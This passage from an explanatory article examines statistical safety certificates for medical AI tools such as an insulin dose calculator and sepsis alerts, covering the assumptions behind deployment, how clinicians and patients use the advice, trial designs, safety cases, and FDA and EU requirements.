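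The tested shield also doesn't meet the theorem's other condition, because it only discourages dangerous recommendations. Suppose the learned rule gives a dangerous dose a probability of 70% and a safe dose 30%. If the penalty multiplies the dangerous dose's probability by 0.05, that dose still has a probability of about 10% after rescaling. A strict shield would set that probability to zero, but it would need a safe fallback for cases where every option looks dangerous.

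A system that makes one decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. Even if α is 1% for each decision, the guarantee allows about three a day to lead to low glucose, whether in the same episode or in separate ones.

A developer can avoid relying on the theorem by running an ordinary safety test on the calculator and shield as one tool. The certificate then covers the shield's mistakes as well as its benefits, but any later change to the forecasting model or thresholds requires a new test. After release, the developer should also record how often the shield intervenes. This rate is available immediately, and a rise could reveal a change in the patient or the learned rule before glucose outcomes do. But if the forecasting model has become inaccurate, the shield may intervene less often as the danger grows.

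## Whether a bound can justify deployment

A certificate for the calculator and shield together is still only a statement about a violation rate. A hospital that wants to release the calculator because of that certificate also has to accept seven premises:

1. The safety constraint describes the harm that matters.
2. The records show when that harm occurs.
3. The test cases represent the patients who will use the calculator.
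4. Similar patients have already taken the doses it recommends.
5. These conditions will last for a stated time.
6. People will use the calculator the way the test assumed.
7. The remaining risk is acceptable compared with current care.

The safety test proves only that the procedure approves a calculator above the limit at most 5% of the time, provided the records are accurate and the cases represent future patients taking the recommended doses. It doesn't establish either condition, so each needs its own evidence, much of which isn't statistical.

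| Premise | Evidence it needs | How it could fail for the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint describes the harm | Judgment of patients and clinicians, incident reports | It counts low glucose but not high glucose |
| The records show the harm | Comparison of the sensor with blood tests | The sensor reads 75 when glucose is 60 |
| The test cases represent future patients | Comparison of the volunteers with the intended users | The volunteers counted carbohydrates unusually well |
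| Similar patients took the recommended doses | Random variation in past doses, or a trial of the calculator | Nobody with similar readings took so much insulin |
| The conditions will last | Records of past drift, monitoring after release | Patients become more sensitive to insulin |
| People will use it as assumed | Observation of ordinary use over months | Patients stop questioning odd doses |
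| The remaining risk is acceptable | Harm rates under current care, and a decision by those affected | The old calculator caused fewer lows |

More test data strengthens only the statistical step. If a hospital is 95% sure of each of the first six premises and its doubts are unrelated, it can be about 74% sure that all six hold. If its doubts are related, that figure could be as low as 70%. Raising the certificate's confidence from 95% to 99% changes neither figure. The hospital can't multiply these figures by the certificate's 95%, because they are degrees of belief about one calculator, while the 95% describes repeated approval studies.

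The hospital can adjust the bound for missed events and drift, but no similar correction exists for a constraint that describes the wrong harm. Suppose the certificate limits recorded lows to 3% of days, the sensor detects at least 80% of true lows, and the hospital assumes that the true rate rises by at most 0.5 percentage points a month. The true rate then starts at no more than 3%/0.8 = 3.75% and stays within a 5% limit for two and a half months.

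### The case for an explicit limit

Supporters compare the certificate with a common alternative, which is to subtract a penalty from the tool's score whenever it causes harm. Thomas and colleagues point out that choosing the size of the penalty takes expertise or extra data analysis. In their insulin simulation, the comparison algorithm penalized hypoglycemia but still often chose settings that increased it. An explicit limit makes the algorithm's designer responsible for keeping harm within it, and a doctor can set the limit without being a statistician.

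The test is also valuable because it can reject an unsafe calculator. Suppose a learned calculator would cause lows on 12% of days. If the test requires 59 independent days without a low, the calculator has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of passing. The hospital doesn't need to understand how the calculator chooses a dose to get this protection.

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address "undesirable behaviors that the user never considered". For example, if a doctor forgets to limit high glucose, the algorithm may allow it.

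### The case against trusting the number

Critics worry that a precise number makes untested assumptions look tested. Suppose patients in the approval study for the same calculator check their glucose with occasional fingerstick tests, which detect only a quarter of their lows. The recorded rate is then 3% instead of 12%. With 1,000 independent days of data, the calculator passes the exact test about 94% of the time. With 10,000 days it almost always passes, so a larger study would make the hospital more confident in the wrong rate.

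The bound also doesn't reflect choices developers make before the test. Gottesman and colleagues grouped sepsis patients into 100 types and had an algorithm learn a rule that assigns a treatment to each type. They repeated the process four times with the same records, changing only the random starting point of the grouping. The new rules agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 types, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Even if all these rules met the same violation limit, a patient's recommended treatment would depend heavily on an arbitrary choice.

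In another experiment, the algorithm could decide only when to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but it had no other treatment to offer them. The overuse disappeared once the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A constraint on deaths alone might not have detected the unnecessary intubations.

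These objections are a good reason not to quote the 5% by itself, but a hospital should still run the test. If it released the calculator without a certificate, it would rely on the same fingerstick records and have no protection against a calculator that did badly even on those records. The hospital should publish the seven premises with the result, including any it hasn't checked.

### What a 5% limit allows

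A 5% limit on the share of patients who experience a violation allows up to 500 violations among 10,000 patients. If the limit applies to days of use instead, the calculator may cause up to 182,500 low days a year among those patients, or 500 per day. Whether either is acceptable depends on what would happen to the same patients without the calculator.

Suppose the limit applies to days. If current care causes lows on 8% of days, 800 of the 10,000 patients go low on a typical day, and a calculator exactly at its limit would prevent 300 of those lows. If current care causes lows on 2% of days, the same calculator would add 300 lows a day, even though its certificate is equally valid in both cases.

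The current rate is usually an estimate too. If a hospital records 40 lows in 500 independent days of current care, the observed rate is 8%, and the lower bound is 5.8% at 97.5% confidence. If a certificate limits the calculator's rate of lows to 5%, also at 97.5% confidence, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the calculator causes fewer lows, as long as both figures apply to the same kind of patient. With 8 lows in 100 days, the observed rate is still 8%, but the lower bound is only 3.5%, so the hospital can't conclude that the calculator is better.

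A very strict limit can also harm patients. Suppose current care causes lows on 8% of days, the calculator's true rate is 3%, and a cautious committee sets the limit ε at 1%. With enough data, the calculator will almost always fail the test, and on a typical day 500 more patients will have lows than if it were in use. The failure probability δ limits only the chance of a wrong approval, so it doesn't account for this harm. A committee should therefore look at the harm rate under current care before it chooses ε.

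Counting lows also ignores their severity. Suppose that 1 low in 100 is severe under current care, and 1 in 20 with the calculator. Current care then causes 800 lows a day, 8 of them severe, while the calculator causes 500, 25 of them severe. The calculator causes fewer lows overall but about three times as many severe ones. A committee might reasonably accept many mild lows for better glucose control, but it needs a separate estimate for severe ones, even if there is too little data for a tight bound.

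Statistics can't determine how many mild lows are as bad as one severe low. Patients have a strong claim to take part in that decision, because they experience both the lows and the benefits of better control. Two patients with the same risk may reasonably choose differently, for example if one lives alone and has nobody to help her during a severe low.

### When people change how they use the advice

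A violation rate measured in actual use depends on both the calculator and how patients use it. Suppose that out of 1,000 recommended doses, 60 would cause a low if patients took them. During the approval study, patients override 100 recommendations, including 40 of the dangerous ones, and the doses they choose instead cause 5 lows. The total is 25 lows, or 2.5%. A year later, patients trust the calculator more and override only 20 recommendations, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The doses they choose instead cause 1 low, but the total rises to 53, or 5.3%, which exceeds a 5% limit even though the calculator hasn't changed.

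Too little trust can have the same effect. If the calculator causes lows after 3% of meals and patients' own doses cause them after 10%, overriding 40% of recommendations at random gives

0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.8%

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. The bias can lead them to follow wrong advice or miss a problem the system didn't flag. The agency considers it stronger in urgent situations, when people have less time to weigh other information. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this, so a hospital should measure the bias in its own staff.

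Alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to frequent warnings, can make a sepsis alert much less useful than its certificate suggests. Suppose an alert misses 5% of septic patients but raises so many false alarms that staff respond to only 60% of its warnings. If they ignore true and false warnings equally often, 43% of septic patients get no response. A second alert with a higher threshold misses 15%, but staff respond to 90% of its warnings, so only about 24% get no response. A hospital that required a miss rate of at most 5% would reject the second alert, even though more septic patients would get a response with it.

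A hospital should measure how clinicians respond to warnings as well as the warnings themselves. The clinicians who tested CARE, for example, corrected flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates.

A developer can account for patients who override the calculator's recommendations by testing it in ordinary use and counting any low blood glucose after a meal as a violation, whatever dose the patient took. The certificate then covers the calculator and patient together. The developer should also record the override rate during the test, because a large change in that rate after release is an early sign that the certificate no longer applies. An unchanged rate does not establish that the certificate still applies, since patients may override just as many recommendations but choose the wrong ones.

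### What silent, staged and randomised trials add

A silent trial, like the Boston hospitals' evaluation of Epic's alert, runs the tool on live patient data without showing staff the output. It can show whether a sepsis alert receives the right data in time and how many cases it misses among current patients. The miss rate is easier to interpret than after release because staff can't prevent cases by responding to the alert. But the trial can't show how staff will respond once they see it.

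A silent trial is less informative for the insulin calculator because, like old records, it can't show what would have happened at a dose the patient didn't take. It can still reveal recommendations that a specialist would consider absurd, and the developer can correct those without risk to patients.

A staged release gives the tool to a small group first and expands only if the results are good. It provides the first evidence of how patients use the recommendations and what happens to those patients. It also limits the damage if a premise is wrong. If the calculator would cause a severe problem for 2% of patients in the first month, releasing it to 100 patients would harm about 2, compared with about 200 if all 10,000 received it at once. The developer has to choose the first patients carefully, because volunteers are often better at managing their diabetes than later patients. If the decision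 to expand depends on repeated tests, δ also has to cover those tests.

A staged release without a comparison group can't separate the effect of the calculator from other changes, such as a new brand of sensor. A health system with several clinics can randomize the order in which they start using the calculator, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. During the rollout, some clinics have the calculator and others don't, so researchers can compare them while allowing for general trends.

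A conventional randomised trial gives the most direct evidence about whether the tool is better than current care, but it needs many more patients than a certificate. Suppose 8% of patients have a violation under current care and the developer expects 5% with the calculator. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about 1,060 patients in each group. A 5% certificate needs at least 59 patients. To detect a fall in a severe harm from 0.1% to 0.05%, the trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group, which is out of reach for most developers.

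The larger trial is worth running when the benefit over current care is in doubt. A certificate alone might be enough to start a small staged release if current care is clearly worse than the limit and the harms are mild and reversible. A randomised trial is much harder to replace for a tool that chooses vasopressor doses in sepsis, where patients can die before anyone recognises a mistake. Even then, the trial's results apply only to the hospitals and years in which it ran, so the tool still has to be monitored afterwards.

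### Writing the argument as a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long used them for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants and railways, and in England the NHS standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to produce one. The seven premises could form the outline of a safety case for the insulin calculator, with the certificate as evidence for one step.

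For each premise, the developer would write down the evidence, its date and the finding that would overturn the premise. The entry on sensor accuracy might cite a comparison with blood tests and name the sensor model. If patients switched to a different sensor, the argument would no longer support release until someone had checked the new one. Such an entry is more useful than a general statement that the data are reliable, because the hospital knows which event to watch for.

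Someone other than the developer should review the argument, since a developer who wants to sell the calculator has a reason to overlook weak evidence. The reviewer could start with the least supported premise rather than the arithmetic of the bound, which is probably the easiest part to get right.

The evidence in a safety case also ages after the case is written. Solozobov proposes scoring the evidence for a deployed model on how complete, recent, reliable and representative it is. In a simulation with payment-fraud records, the combined score fell while outcomes remained unknown, even without drift. After 60 days, it was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 when the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. Solozobov did not establish a score below which an organisation should withdraw a model, and the results may not carry over to medicine. A hospital could still use the four criteria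 to decide which parts of a safety case need new evidence.

### What the FDA requires

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions, according to the FDA:

- It doesn't process medical images or signals, or patterns such as a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
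- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The insulin calculator doesn't qualify if it uses a continuous glucose monitor or gives advice directly to patients. A sepsis alert that calls for urgent action doesn't qualify either, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. TechTarget reported that the FDA's earlier guidance named sepsis prediction among the uses the agency would regulate. The current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is not legally binding.

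A certificate wouldn't satisfy the condition about independent review, because a doctor who knows that a tool causes harm in at most 5% of cases still doesn't know why it recommends a treatment for a given patient. The FDA recommends giving her a plain description of the method, the data behind it, the results of validation studies and any missing inputs. This information could help her judge whether the test patients resembled her own.

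The FDA's *Product Classification* places insulin calculators that use glucose monitors in Class 2, a category with specific requirements for each type of device. Under *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018), the manufacturer must provide "robust data" that the recommendations are clinically valid and that users understand them. It must also justify the glucose sensor accuracy that the device needs and reduce the risk from remaining dosing errors to a "clinically acceptable level". The rule gives no number for that level and doesn't mention a confidence bound.

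The FDA does require probabilistic bounds for the sensors. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) includes these minimums for adults:

| Sensor reading | Required accuracy | 95% lower bound on the share that are accurate must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 15 mg/dL of blood glucose | 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 40 mg/dL | 98% |
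| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | 70% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Within 40% | 99% |

The last requirement has the same form as a safety test with ε at 1% and δ at 5%. Meeting it takes at least 299 independent readings with no error above 40%. The rule doesn't specify how to count repeated readings from one person, which could make a large difference.

These bounds apply to ranges of sensor readings rather than ranges of true glucose, so they limit how wrong a low reading can be but set no minimum for the share of true lows that the sensor detects. For example, a reading of 78 when the true value is 68 is within 15%, so it counts as accurate even though the sensor has missed a low. The manufacturer must describe the rate of missed alerts in the labelling, and a developer would need that rate to estimate true lows from recorded ones.

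Software that controls an insulin pump directly goes beyond decision support, but the FDA's rule for it covers several assumptions that a certificate leaves open. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data from representative patients and a study of whether people can use the device safely. When the FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer must also collect data after release to confirm safe use and look for rare harms. The FDA decides whether the clinical performance is appropriate, again without a numerical limit on harm.

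US law also allows a manufacturer to seek approval for a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. Updates that follow the approved plan don't need a new application. A developer could put the safety test in such a plan, with ε, δ and the maximum number of updates fixed in advance.

The FDA withdrew its general 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The specific rules for insulin devices are separate regulations.

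### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a bound on the tool itself. Its Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to finish testing them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before release (European Commission, *Article 9*). These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

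A certificate would be a natural way to meet the testing requirement, because the developer has to choose the constraint, ε and δ before seeing the test results. But Article 9 doesn't define a probabilistic threshold or require a confidence level. A developer might argue that an observed violation rate of 4.9% meets a 5% threshold, even if the upper bound on the true rate is 9%. Regulators or technical standards would have to rule out that reading.

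Article 9 also covers risks outside the certificate. Developers must consider foreseeable misuse and keep reviewing the risks while the system is in use, including with data collected after release. They must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify a maximum harm rate or require a comparison with current care, so a developer of an insulin calculator would still have to explain why 500 lows among 10,000 patients are acceptable.
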